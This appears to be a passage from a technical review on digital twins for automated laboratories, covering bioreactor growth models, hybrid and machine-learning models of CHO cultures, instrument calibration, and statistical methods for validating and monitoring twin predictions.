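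The inverse loop also has the identifiability problem. Suppose two substances on the surface turn into each other, with rate constants k₁ in one direction and k₂ in the other. Once they reach equilibrium, the ratio of their amounts depends only on k₁/k₂, so the spectrum would be the same if both reactions were ten times as fast. To find the individual rate constants, a researcher has to change the temperature or pressure and record how quickly the spectrum adjusts. A twin that returns a result within minutes makes this easier, because the researcher can still change the conditions while the sample is in the instrument.

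## Modelling cell cultures and biological assays

The equations for a cell culture resemble the rate laws for a chemical reaction, except that the cells are both the catalyst and one of the products. The cells multiply as they consume sugar, so consumption speeds up. For a familiar organism in a familiar medium, these equations can predict growth, sugar and oxygen well enough to plan a feeding schedule. They are much less useful for newly modified cells, and they don't predict contamination.

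| Step | What a model can usually predict | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of a known strain in a known medium | Biomass, sugar and oxygen over time | A few measured cultures |
| Production of a protein by a known strain | The amount, within the tested temperatures and feeds | Cultures across those conditions |
| An instrument's reading of a sample | The reading, if the sample's contents are known | Calibration with known samples |
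| Behaviour of a new genetic construct | Little before the first culture | Data from the construct itself |
| Contamination | How often it happens, at best | Records of past failures |

### Growth, sugar and oxygen in a fed-batch culture

In a fed-batch culture, a pump adds concentrated sugar while the cells grow. The pump adds it gradually because the bacterium *Escherichia coli* excretes acetate when it takes up glucose too fast. The usual growth model is the Monod equation, which the biologist Jacques Monod developed in the 1940s:

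μ = μ_max × S/(K_S + S).

Here S is the glucose concentration and μ is the growth rate per gram of existing cells. Growth approaches μ_max when glucose is plentiful and runs at half that rate when S equals K_S. Four balances then describe the vessel:

dV/dt = F
dX/dt = μX − (F/V)X
dS/dt = (F/V)(S_f − S) − (μ/Y)X
dO/dt = k_La(O* − O) − q_O X.

V is the volume, F the feed rate and X the cell concentration. The terms with F/V describe dilution by the feed, which contains glucose at concentration S_f. The yield Y is the mass of cells that grows from each gram of glucose. In the last line, O is dissolved oxygen, O* is its saturation value, k_La measures how fast stirring and aeration supply it, and q_O is how fast each gram of cells uses it.

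Schröder-Kleeberg, Zoellkau and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling of Escherichia coli Batch and Fed-Batch Processes*, use balances like these for K-12, a harmless laboratory strain, with extra terms for acetate and for the sugar that cells burn just to stay alive. Suppose a 10-millilitre reactor contains 10 grams of K-12 cells per litre and 0.05 grams of glucose per litre. With μ_max = 0.4 per hour, K_S = 0.05 grams per litre and Y = 0.5, the growth rate is 0.2 per hour. If the feed contains 600 grams of glucose per litre, a pump rate of 67 microlitres an hour exactly replaces what the cells consume. Over the next six minutes, or 0.1 hours:

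- Biomass rises by 0.1 × (0.2 × 10 − 0.0067 × 10) = 0.193, to 10.19 grams per litre.
- Glucose stays at 0.05 grams per litre, because 4 grams per litre per hour flow in and the cells take up the same amount.
- Oxygen settles at 7.1 − 1,600/400 = 3.1 milligrams per litre, or 44% of saturation, if each gram of cells uses 0.16 grams of oxygen an hour and k_La is 400 per hour.

If the pump keeps pace with growth, the model predicts that oxygen will run out when biomass reaches about 18 grams per litre, roughly three hours later. A twin could use this forecast to warn an agent that its feeding plan would use up the oxygen.

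Stopping the pump in the same example is a useful check on the software, because the cells would then use up 90% of the remaining glucose in little more than a minute. A program that calculated the change in a single six-minute step would give a glucose concentration of −0.35 grams per litre, which is impossible, so the solver has to take much shorter steps. Oxygen changes even faster, and Schröder-Kleeberg and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating its balance point directly.

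The Monod equation assumes that one nutrient limits growth, but many media also contain yeast extract, a mixture of amino acids, vitamins and other nutrients. Schröder-Kleeberg and colleagues therefore treated the extract as an additional nutrient source and compared versions of the model that divided it into one, two or three parts. Before feeding began, the versions fitted about equally well. Over the whole run, the one-part version had a 40% larger error than the others. A third part did not improve the fit and made the parameter estimates much less certain.

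The team then used parameters from cultures with 7.5 grams of yeast extract per litre to predict growth at concentrations up to 20 grams per litre. As the concentration rose from 5 to 20 grams per litre, the first phase shortened from 11 hours to 6, and the team judged from the plotted curves that the model predicted growth adequately. They also applied the model to five brands of yeast extract, but fitted the parameters again for each one. This confirms that the equations are flexible enough to fit different brands, but doesn't show that they could predict growth on a new one. The differences between brands matter, since one gave 23% more biomass than the reference.

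### A hundred cultures that stretched the model

*Automated high-throughput screening combined with model-assisted analysis* (Schröder-Kleeberg, Kaspersetz and colleagues, 2026) applied a related model to 100 robot-run cultures at the Technical University of Berlin. The cells were a K-12 strain that makes an antibody fragment (Fab) and leaks it into the medium. The team tested 32 combinations of six settings, including temperature, feed rate and the dose of a chemical that switches on production. They measured biomass, glucose, acetate, oxygen, acidity, and the Fab in both the whole culture and the medium alone.

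The group's existing model fitted the reference condition but deviated at higher feed rates and at other doses of the chemical. It assumed that once production began, the cells would use all the glucose they burned to make Fab, but at higher feed rates they also kept growing. The team added a limit on how much of the metabolism production can occupy and fitted it to the new cultures. The revised model describes the data better, but the team did not test it on cultures left out of the fit.

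The team repeated one of the best conditions in larger, 150-millilitre reactors. The yield of Fab was again about 0.7 grams per litre. Using the model, they estimated that cells burst at a rate of 0.048 per hour, compared with as little as 0.009 in the small reactors. If no new cells grew, about 19% would burst within a day at the lower rate and 68% at the higher one. A twin calibrated on the small reactors could therefore predict the yield in the larger ones correctly but badly underestimate how many cells burst. Burst cells release material that makes the product harder to purify, so the error might matter to the next step of the workflow.

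The way the robot delivers the feed also affects the culture. The small reactors receive it in pulses, usually every five minutes. In the worked example, each pulse would raise glucose by about 0.33 grams per litre, and the cells would use up nearly all of it within four minutes. When Schröder-Kleeberg and colleagues compared pulses with continuous feeding in the larger reactors, pulses gave about 1.4 times as much Fab, and continuous feeding made cells burst about 1.8 times as fast. Adding pulses to the simple model would not reproduce these differences, because its constant yield means that the same amount of glucose produces the same biomass however it is delivered.

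Oxygen also ran out in many of the small reactors during production, probably because burst cells made the liquid foam. The team left those periods out of the fit, so the estimated rates apply only to undisturbed cultures. An agent running the same experiment in a twin based on those rates would not encounter foam.

### Keeping the balances and fitting the rates

Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cells, which manufacturers use to make antibodies, are harder to model than *E. coli*. A hybrid model keeps the mass balances, which are certain, and uses a statistical model fitted to past cultures for the rates, which are not. In a perfusion culture, fresh medium flows in continuously while a filter keeps the cells in the vessel. For a dissolved substance with concentration c, and at constant volume,

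dc/dt = R(s) + D(c_in − c).

D is the number of vessel volumes of medium that flow through each day, and c_in is the concentration of the substance in the fresh medium. R(s) is the rate at which the cells make or consume the substance when the culture is in state s, which includes cell density, temperature and chemistry.

Suppose the medium contains 6 grams of glucose per litre, D is 1.3, and the concentration in the vessel falls from 4 to 3 grams per litre in a day. If we use the concentration at the start of the day, the flow added 1.3 × (6 − 4) = 2.6 grams per litre, so the cells must have consumed 3.6. If D had been 2.0 and the cells had consumed the same amount, the concentration would have risen to 4.4.

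The balance holds at any flow rate, even an untested one. The risky assumption is that the cells would still consume 3.6 grams. With more fresh medium they might multiply and consume more, and the statistical model can learn this only from cultures run at similar flow rates.

Keeping the balances in a hybrid model seems to help when conditions change. The review *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2025) describes a test with data from 81 CHO cultures. Researchers trained models on cultures that made less than 580 milligrams of antibody per litre and tested them on cultures that made more. The hybrid model's error rose by 5–10%, while a purely statistical model's error rose by 50–80%. The statistical model was a form of linear regression, so a more flexible one might have narrowed the gap. Hybrid models can also correct known weaknesses in mechanistic models. In *Advancing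 hybrid modeling of Saccharomyces cerevisiae fermentation with mixed carbon sources*, a mechanistic model of yeast overestimated growth late in the culture. The hybrid version followed the measurements more closely, including in test cultures.

### A hybrid twin that steered CHO cultures

Gadiyar, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Self‐Driving Development of Perfusion Processes for Monoclonal Antibody Production*, connected a hybrid model to a commercial platform with 24 robotic 250 mL reactors. They first ran 24 cultures of one CHO cell line, clone A, at different flow rates, temperatures, stirring speeds and doses of pyruvate, a nutrient. Each day they measured the number, size and viability of the cells, and glucose, lactate, ammonium and several other quantities. They modelled R(s) with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a rate from similar past situations and gives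 an uncertainty with each prediction.

The team tested the model by training it on 23 cultures, predicting the remaining one three days ahead, and repeating this for all 24. For every variable, the typical error was less than half of that variable's standard deviation, which leaves less than about a quarter of the variance unexplained. That is good for living cells. However, CHO cultures change slowly, so a forecast of no change might also do well and would be a useful comparison. All 24 cultures came from one experiment with one clone, so the test did not measure how accurately the model would predict a different batch of cells.

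A second, harder experiment lasted 27 days. For about 20 of those days, the software chose new settings daily for five reactors, and a person approved each change. One reactor contained clone A and four contained clone B, which came from the same host cells but made a different antibody. The model had no earlier data on clone B, so the software retrained it each day.

For clone A, the target was for cells to fill 30% of the culture volume, compared with the usual level of below 20%. The software reached it, mainly by increasing the flow of medium. For clone B, one target was to keep 98% of the cells alive. The software's settings swung widely until day 14, and viability improved only after day 15. Gadiyar and colleagues conclude that the model did not represent the new clone well enough on day 9, when the software took control, and needed data from the first half of the run. In other reactors,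 the software's task was to keep ammonium low by adding pyruvate. When the team injected extra ammonium on day 13 to test it, the software added more pyruvate.

Reaching a target is weaker evidence for a model than it may seem. A thermostat can keep a house at 20 °C by measuring and correcting, without predicting anything. The software could also correct its errors using the daily measurements, so it could have succeeded with a mediocre model. An agent working in a twin with no physical culture behind it would have no real measurements to correct the model, so errors in the predicted rates would build up over the 27 days.

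### A statistical model that was too optimistic

Richter, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning‐Powered Optimization of a CHO Cell Cultivation Process*, used a neural network instead of mass balances. They trained it on 58 CHO cultures, most of them in robotic reactors of 10 to 15 millilitres, to predict four outcomes from eight culture settings and the time. They then generated a million combinations of settings, kept those with the highest predicted antibody concentration, and ran 17 of them as cultures.

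| Outcome the settings were meant to raise | Predicted | Measured | Standard process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody (5 cultures) | About 5 g/L | 4.46 g/L at best | 3.15 g/L |
| Peak cell density (4 cultures) | 25–26 million per mL | 19–22 million per mL | About 24 million per mL |

All five antibody cultures did better than the standard process, so the network helped find improvements even though its predictions were too high. For cell density, it recommended settings that did worse than the standard process. Some overestimation is expected, because the highest of a million predictions is partly luck, like the best of 20 noisy yields. An agent that optimises inside a twin searches in the same way.

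The best culture made 4.65 grams of antibody per litre, only 1.3% below the predicted 4.71. But the network had overestimated the culture's peak cell density by 17% and underestimated the productivity of each cell by 20%. It had no constraint to keep its four outputs consistent with one another. A model with a mass balance for the antibody would calculate the total from the number of cells and how much each one makes.

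### Simulating the reading separately from the biology

A twin can often simulate how an instrument measures a sample even when it cannot predict what the sample contains. *Bayesian calibration, process modeling and uncertainty quantification in biotechnology* separates these tasks into a process model, which describes what happens in the culture, and a calibration model, which describes how an instrument responds to it. For example, Schröder-Kleeberg and colleagues estimated biomass from the cloudiness of samples measured in a plate reader. The plate reader differed systematically from the instrument they had used to calibrate cloudiness against dry weight, so they corrected its readings by a factor of 2.7. A twin that left out this correction would misestimate the biomass in every sample, even with a perfect model of growth.

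In qPCR, the number of DNA copies after n cycles is

N_n = N₀(1 + E)ⁿ,

where N₀ is the starting number and E is the efficiency, which is 1 if every copy doubles. To turn this into a reading, the modeller makes fluorescence proportional to N_n, adds a background signal and noise, and lets the curve level off as the reagents run out. Laboratories report the cycle at which the signal crosses a threshold. A sample with a tenth of the DNA crosses it 3.3 cycles later if E is 1 and 3.6 cycles later if E is 0.9. With a layer like this, a simulation such as PRISM's could give an agent curves to interpret, including a suspicious signal in a control well.

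The formula needs a value for N₀. If the sample is a purchased DNA standard, N₀ can be calculated from the concentration on the label and the twin's record of transfers. If the sample comes from treated cells, N₀ depends on how the cells responded to the treatment. A modeller who guesses N₀ will get a realistic curve that contains no information about the treatment.

Binding assays have the same limitation. For a simple one-to-one interaction, the fraction of target molecules that are bound is L/(K_d + L), where L is the concentration of free binder and K_d is the concentration at which half the targets are occupied. At a free concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a K_d of 5 nanomolar occupies 67% of the targets, and one with a K_d of 50 nanomolar occupies 17%. The twin can simulate either reading, but nobody knows which K_d to use for a newly designed protein. Google Research reports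 that its agents found protein binders with single-digit nanomolar K_d values by working with physical laboratory robots, which supplied this missing information.

A sample and its measurement are harder to model separately when the sample is alive. *Control of parallelized bioreactors II* describes an automated test of enzyme activity in *E. coli* from 48 small reactors. The cells kept growing during the test and interfered with the reading, so the statistical analysis had to include both effects.

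### When there is no equation to use

New constructs are the most common gap in what a twin can predict. Clones A and B came from the same host cells, but the antibody gene sits at a random place in each genome, and the twin had no equation relating that place to growth rate. One remedy is to retrain the twin during the run. *Automated regression of bioreactor models using a Bayesian approach for parallel cultivations* (Luna, Mione and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with wide ranges for the parameters, narrows them as measurements arrive, and predicts the rest of the run. The paper applies it to *E. coli* data from a platform with 24 small reactors. But the method needs a physical culture, so it cannot help an agent that is still choosing which construct to grow.

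The internal state of the cells is another gap. *Automated multi-dataset INST 13C metabolic flux analysis at microliter scale* (2026) followed labelled carbon through robotic cultures of *Corynebacterium glutamicum*, a soil bacterium common in industry. The reaction rates inside the cells were consistent, but the amounts of intermediate compounds varied. A model that tracks only biomass and sugar would treat such cultures as identical, though they might react differently to a sudden change.

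Researchers often remove contaminated data before modelling begins. Richter and colleagues, for example, removed 19 data points because of contamination or problems with the analytical equipment. A twin trained on the remaining data will never reproduce these failures, and the same is true of the empty dispense that Ayeche and colleagues replaced.

Builders have three ways to fill such gaps. One is to draw outcomes from past data by picking a random previous culture that ran under the same conditions. This preserves realistic combinations of readings, such as oxygen and sugar falling together. But it requires many repeats, and most of the Berlin conditions had only two or three. Even a good archive gives only a rough estimate of how often rare failures occur. If 2 of 100 past cultures became contaminated, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%.

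A twin can also include a random effect, which shifts a whole culture or batch instead of a single reading. Suppose the growth rate averages 0.2 per hour and varies by 5% between batches. After ten hours of unrestricted growth, a batch with a rate 5% above average will contain about 10% more cells. Three cultures from the same starter flask would share most of this shift, so averaging them would not remove it. If the twin adds only independent noise to each reading, an agent that measures one batch three times will appear to reduce its error more than it would in a real laboratory.

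The third option is to leave the outcome undefined. The twin reports that the culture ran and that the robot took the samples, but gives no antibody yield. An assessor can still check whether the agent planned suitable controls and sampling times. The test covers less this way, but that is better than scoring the agent on an invented yield for a construct that nobody has grown.

### Virtual cells as a future component

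A more ambitious solution is to model the cell itself. In a hybrid twin, such a model could replace the fitted rates R(s). The balances would still handle flow and dilution, while the cell model would predict from the genome how fast a new construct grows and what it makes. If this worked, the twin could cover experiments for which no similar cultures exist.

Whole-cell models try to simulate a cell's behaviour through explicit mechanisms. The best-known early example, by Karr and colleagues in 2012, represents the roughly 525 genes of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a very small bacterium, through 28 linked sub-models. Its predictions of whether the cell could survive without a particular gene matched experiments in 79% of cases. That is impressive for a model of an entire organism, but a bioreactor twin must predict growth rates and yields, not just whether cells survive.

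Learned "virtual cells" are neural networks trained on large collections of measurements, often of gene activity in individual cells. They can in principle learn patterns that nobody has written equations for. In 2025, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders tested how well several such networks predicted changes in gene activity in unseen experiments where researchers had altered one or two genes. None did better than deliberately simple methods, such as adding the measured effects of altering each gene alone. Newer networks may do better, but they would still have to predict quantities such as oxygen use and antibody yield from gene activity.

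Models trained on cultures rather than on gene activity are less general but closer to what a twin needs. *On the Prediction of pDNA Productivity Across Diverse Bioprocesses* trains hybrid models on 11 datasets, covering different bacterial hosts, media and plasmids (small rings of DNA), and tests them on three others. It also studies how to use a few additional experiments to adapt the models to process conditions unlike those in the training data.

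Any cell model proposed for a twin could be tested in a similar way, by using it to predict how new clones will grow before anyone cultures them. Its predictions should be compared with a simple guess, such as that each new clone will behave like the average of the previous ones. Collecting the evidence will take time. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative. Running reactors in parallel saves time, since a platform like Gadiyar and colleagues' could grow 24 new clones in the same month.

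## Checking predictions against executed experiments

A fair way to test a cell model, or any other layer of a digital twin, is to record its prediction before running the experiment. The outcome depends on which experiments the team chooses, how much their results vary between repeats, and whether anyone adjusts the model after seeing the data.

### Preparing the test

Validation begins with verification, because a comparison with experiments can't separate a solver error from a flaw in the chemical model. A simple check is to halve the solver's time step and see whether the prediction changes. For a first-order reaction with a rate constant of 0.10 per minute, the exact conversion after 15 minutes is 77.7%. A basic solver gives 79.4% with one-minute steps and 78.5% with half-minute steps, so the step size alone can cause an error of nearly 2 percentage points. Once the software passes,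 the team freezes it and its parameters so that the version they test is the one they will use.

The team then measures repeatability, which depends on what counts as a repeat. In the green campaign of Ayeche and colleagues, ten readings of the same well had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 colour units. Wells filled separately with the same recipe typically differed by 0.9 units, and when the robot prepared the recipe again during the campaign, the colour differed from the original by 3.6 units. A repeat should therefore include everything that varies between real runs, such as fresh solutions, different wells and different days.

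Running pairs of identical experiments across the intended range is an efficient way to estimate the standard deviation of a single run. If the two results in a pair differ by d, the estimate from m pairs is √(Σd²/2m). Small samples give rough estimates. If five repeats of one experiment have a standard deviation of 3 yield points, the true value could plausibly be between 1.8 and 8.6. The same estimate from twenty pairs would narrow that range to between 2.3 and 4.3.

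The next step is to write down the predictions and the tolerance before the robot starts. Zhang (2026), in *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted*, did this for a statistical model that predicts the size of droplets formed in the tiny channels of microfluidic chips. Zhang set aside all 87 measurements that involved one detergent, Triton X-100, and stated in advance that the average error had to be below 11.4%. When Zhang revealed the measurements, the error was 19.8%. Without that stated limit, it would have been easy to call the error reasonable for an unfamiliar detergent.

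The tolerance must include the laboratory's own scatter. If a model error of 3 yield points is acceptable for a decision and the repeatability is also 3 points, the limit on the total error is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points.

The held-out experiments should span the range in which people will use the twin, including its edges. They should also differ from the calibration data in the same way that future experiments will. Zhang's model had an average error of 5.3% when a random fifth of the data served as the test set, but 11.7% when the test set contained only chip geometries missing from the training data. In the random split, 99.5% of the test geometries also appeared in the training data, so the 5.3% error is weak evidence of how well the model predicts results for a new geometry.

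The number of experiments also affects how likely a team is to catch a faulty model. Suppose a model's 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the result nine times out of ten, contain it only 70% of the time. If the team runs ten experiments and rejects the model when six or fewer results fall inside their intervals, it has a 35% chance of catching the fault. With forty experiments and a cutoff that gives a similar risk of rejecting a sound model, the chance rises to about 89%.

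### Running the experiments

If a robot works from the coolest condition to the hottest, the effect of an ageing reagent will look like an effect of temperature. Randomising the order prevents this, and randomising positions on a plate similarly keeps differences between wells from being mistaken for differences between recipes. Ayeche and colleagues filled ten wells with a single batch of dye and repeated this for five colours. The camera readings differed between wells by an average of 2.8 to 3.6 units in the evening, and by up to 5.0 in daylight. The same four wells stood out repeatedly. The team recommends assigning recipes to random wells and measuring a stable reference at the start and end of each run.

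The team should also record the actual conditions and decide beforehand how to use them. If the planned temperature is 80 °C but the measured temperature is 77 °C, comparing the result with the prediction for 80 °C tests the whole twin, including its heater model, while comparing it with the prediction for 77 °C tests only the chemistry. Both are useful, but an agent planning an experiment has only the intended temperature. The flow test in *Self-Building Labs* also used measured starting conditions.

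### Comparing ten predicted yields

Suppose a twin predicts a reaction's yield at ten temperatures held out from its calibration. Repeated runs at the same temperature have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The twin's 90% intervals extend 4.9 points (1.645 × 3) either side of each prediction, so they account for variation between runs but not for error in the model.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Measured yield | Error (predicted − measured) | Inside the interval? |
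|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 °C | 41% | 47% | −6 | No |
| 55 °C | 48% | 55% | −7 | No |
| 60 °C | 55% | 56% | −1 | Yes |
| 65 °C | 61% | 65% | −4 | Yes |
| 70 °C | 67% | 64% | +3 | Yes |
| 75 °C | 72% | 75% | −3 | Yes |
| 80 °C | 76% | 75% | +1 | Yes |
| 85 °C | 79% | 71% | +8 | No |
| 90 °C | 82% | 78% | +4 | Yes |
| 95 °C | 84% | 77% | +7 | No |

**Mean error.** The ten errors average only +0.2 points because the twin's predictions are mostly too low in the cool half of the range and too high in the hot half, so the errors nearly cancel. The mean error is useful for detecting a constant offset, such as an instrument that always reads high, but poor for detecting other kinds of error.

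**Root-mean-square error.** Squaring the errors stops them from cancelling. The squares add up to 250, so the root-mean-square error is √(250/10) = 5 points. Part of this is the laboratory's own scatter. If that scatter is independent of the model's error, the squares of the two add:

5² = 3² + (model error)²,

so the model contributes about √(25 − 9) = 4 points. This exceeds the 3-point tolerance in the earlier example. A perfect model would reach a total error of 5 through scatter alone only about once in 500 tests. Ten runs do not pin down the size of the model error, however, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 6 points.

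The calculation also depends on a realistic estimate of repeatability. If the team measured the 3-point repeatability in a single afternoon but the ten runs took two weeks, some of the 4 points attributed to model error may be day-to-day variation. A very noisy laboratory can also make a poor model hard to detect. If repeatability were 10 points, a 4-point model error would raise the total only to 10.8.

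Mertens and Denil (2025) warn in *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* that predictions close to zero distort relative errors. A predicted yield of 2% and a measured yield of 3% give a relative error of 50%, although the difference is well within the scatter.

Six of the ten results fall inside the 90% intervals. If the intervals were sound, the chance of six or fewer would be about 1%. They are probably too narrow because they leave out the model's error. With a total error of 5 points, intervals of ±4.9 should contain about 68% of results. To contain 90%, they would have to be about ±8.2.

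High coverage is useful only when the intervals are reasonably narrow, because an interval from 0 to 100% contains every possible yield. In one of Zhang's tests, the 90% intervals contained 91% of results from the original data but only 55% of results from other published studies. In a later version, Zhang set the width of the intervals using chip geometries that the model had not trained on. Coverage of the outside studies rose to 85%, but the average interval widened to 90 micrometres. The median single droplet in the original data was 86 micrometres across, so an interval that wide is little help to someone designing a chip.

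Many neural-network methods base their intervals on the model's uncertainty about its own prediction, which can be small even if real results vary widely. According to *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026), such intervals may not contain the stated share of results without further calibration. One remedy is conformal prediction, which sets the interval's width from the model's errors on a separate set of measurements. It works on average if future experiments resemble those measurements. Zhang's first intervals used this method and failed on the outside studies because those studies differed from the measurements used to set the width.

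If the twin is meant to predict the spread of results as well as the average, the team needs repeated runs at the same condition. It can then plot the fraction of real runs below each yield, do the same for the simulated runs, and measure the area between the two curves. This would reveal faults like the one in the pouring trials of Darvish and colleagues, where the averages were close but the simulated pours varied less than the real ones.

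Combining different conditions in one plot can hide serious errors. Suppose a twin predicts yields of 60% at 50 °C and 80% at 90 °C, but the real yields are 80% and 60%. The combined distributions match perfectly, although both predictions are wrong by 20 points. Small samples can also hide errors. With ten runs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test shows a significant difference at the 5% level only if the two cumulative distributions differ by at least 41 percentage points somewhere.

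**Ranking.** An agent looking for the best conditions mainly needs the twin to rank them correctly. The rank correlation between predicted and measured yields is 0.94, where 1 means identical order. Most of this correlation arises because hot runs yield more than cool ones, and among the five hottest runs it is only 0.56. From 75 to 95 °C, the twin predicts a gain of 12 points, but the laboratory measured 2. An agent in the twin would therefore learn to keep raising the temperature, for almost no benefit in the laboratory. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 3√2, or 4.2 points, so the team would need several more runs to tell whether there is any gain.

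The last step is to state the conditions and purpose to which the result applies. As Mertens and Denil point out, using the model under other conditions or for another purpose requires a new test. Here, all five results from 60 to 80 °C fall inside the intervals, and the root-mean-square error is only 2.7 points. This doesn't validate the twin for that range, because the range was chosen after seeing the results, and the best stretch of any ten runs will look good. It would be reasonable to test the range with a new set of held-out experiments.

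### When the best parameters are still wrong

The pattern in the yields suggests model discrepancy, which remains however well the parameters fit. It would arise if, for example, the model left out a reaction that destroys the product at high temperatures. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed the most widely used way of representing discrepancy in 2001. As O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, writes it,

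zᵢ = η(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ.

Here zᵢ is a measurement under conditions xᵢ, η is the simulator's output with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy and εᵢ is the measurement error. Ordinary calibration leaves out δ, so the parameters shift to compensate and end up with values that fit the data but are physically wrong.

O'Hagan's example is a simple machine. In the model, the work it produces is βx, where x is the effort someone puts in. The true value of β is 0.65, but friction makes the real output 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), which falls further below the straight line as the effort increases. Fitting the straight line to measurements with x between 0.1 and 4 gives these estimates:

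| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

The true value is about 3 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and more than 6 with 91, so collecting more data makes the modeller more certain of a wrong value. The estimate also depends on which values of x are measured. Unlimited measurements with x between 2 and 6 would give 0.529. The absorbance of dark dye mixtures levels off in a similar way, so a modeller who fits the proportional formula to them will underestimate the strength of the dye.

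Adding δ helps only partly. Modellers usually represent δ as a flexible curve, using a Gaussian process. In the machine example, the uncertainty in β is then much wider and no longer shrinks around the wrong value. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more measurements. But the estimate of β is still off, because for any value of β some curve δ makes the total fit perfectly, and the data cannot determine how to divide the total between them. Tuo and Wu (2017), in *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model*, likewise describe the approach as unstable for estimating parameters but more robust for predicting physical results.

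The measurements do not determine δ outside their range. In O'Hagan's example, they stop at x = 4. The prediction at x = 6 is still acceptable, but more data below 4 does not improve it, and predictions get worse as x increases further. Knowledge from other sources can help constrain δ. In this example, friction cannot affect the output at zero effort and should reduce it more and more as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, recovered the true β only with realistic assumptions of this kind about δ. In a chemical twin, the equivalent might be knowing that a breakdown reaction missing from the model can only lower the yield and must speed up with temperature.

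Smyl (2025), in *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation*, distinguishes between widening the uncertainty to cover a model's error and adding a term that represents the error. For the ten yields, the modeller could widen the intervals to ±8.2 points, which would reflect the twin's actual error but leave its recommendation at 95 °C. Or the modeller could fit a straight line to the errors and subtract it, leaving a scatter of about 2.8 points, close to the laboratory's repeatability. At 110 °C the line gives an error of 11.5 points, but no experiment supports extending it that far. Either correction uses the ten runs as calibration data, so the corrected twin needs to be tested against new held-out experiments.

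### Common ways to overstate accuracy

Testing a model on data that resemble its calibration data is a harder mistake to spot than testing it on the calibration data themselves, and it can lead a team to choose the wrong model. For one of Zhang's datasets, a neural network and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had almost the same error in random tests (5.4% and 5.3%). On detergents missing from the training data, the neural network's average error was 21% and the random forest's was 9%.

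Easy test conditions have a similar effect, and it can be hard to tell which conditions are easy. All 87 Triton X-100 measurements fell within the training data's range for every model input. Even so, 85% of the predicted droplets were too large, because the new detergent changed how those inputs affect droplet size. Zhang found no statistic based on the inputs alone that reliably identified which individual predictions would fail.

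Successful demonstrations are weak evidence that a twin is accurate. Ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%. Demonstrations also test the laboratory more than the twin, since a twin that always predicted success would have a perfect record. The test therefore needs some runs that the twin predicts will fail. These can be harmless, such as drawing slightly more dyed water than a reservoir should hold. If these runs succeed, the twin is producing false alarms. Teams can detect false clearances, where the twin predicts success but the run fails, only by carrying out runs that the twin has passed.

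Dropping even a few failed runs can change the conclusion. Suppose the team finds reasons to exclude the two yields with the largest errors from the set of ten. The root-mean-square error falls from 5 to 4.1 points, and the estimated model error from 4 to 2.8. Six of the remaining eight results fall inside the 90% intervals. A sound model would do that badly or worse 19% of the time, so a twin that clearly failed on all ten yields now appears to pass. The team should decide before the runs what counts as an invalid experiment, and report every exclusion and the result with and without it. If a run fails because a pump stalled, it may be invalid as a test of kinetics, but it still tests the twin's prediction that the run would finish.

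Automatic records make exclusions easier to detect. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that simulates the outcome of each robot action beforehand, compares it with what the cameras and sensors then record, and logs possible causes of any mismatch. The system stores each record under a code calculated from its contents, so any later change is detectable.

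### Following a laboratory that changes

A twin that passes validation may later become inaccurate as the laboratory changes. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), instrument drift, ageing reagents and changes in the surroundings can quickly degrade decision rules that assume a laboratory stays the same. Some of these changes affect only the current state, such as the volume in a reservoir, and others affect the model's parameters.

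State estimation handles the first kind by combining the twin's prediction with a sensor reading, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. The standard method is the Kalman filter. Suppose the twin's account of transfers gives 5,200 microlitres in a reservoir, with a standard deviation of 100, and a balance indicates 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The weight on the new reading is

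K = 100²/(100² + 50²) = 0.8,

so the new estimate is 5,200 + 0.8 × (5,000 − 5,200) = 5,040 microlitres, and its standard deviation falls to 45. After each further transfer, the software adds some variance to allow for errors in the model. Smyl explains that if this addition is too small, the filter becomes overconfident, and if it is too large, the filter makes too little use of the model. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* describes a variant called KalmanNet, in which a neural network learns the weight K from data when nobody knows the sizes of the errors.

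A filter can also hide a fault. If a worn pipette takes 3% too much every time, the filter keeps correcting the estimated volume from the balance readings, so the current estimate stays accurate. But the forecast for an overnight run will be wrong because there are no balance readings to correct it. The team should save the corrections and check the model's parameters if the corrections keep going in the same direction.

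A control chart applies this idea to all of the twin's predictions. The software plots the error of each new run and raises an alarm if the error exceeds set limits, usually three standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 5 yield points, the limits are ±15. The chart catches sudden failures but is slow to catch drift. After a lasting shift of 5 points, it would take 44 runs on average to raise an alarm.

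A cumulative-sum chart is faster because small errors in the same direction add up. After each run, with error e and normal standard deviation σ, it updates a total:

C = max(0, previous C + e/σ − 0.5).

A second total tracks errors in the opposite direction, and the alarm sounds when either total exceeds 5. This method detects the same 5-point shift after about 10 runs on average and gives a false alarm about once in 465 runs.

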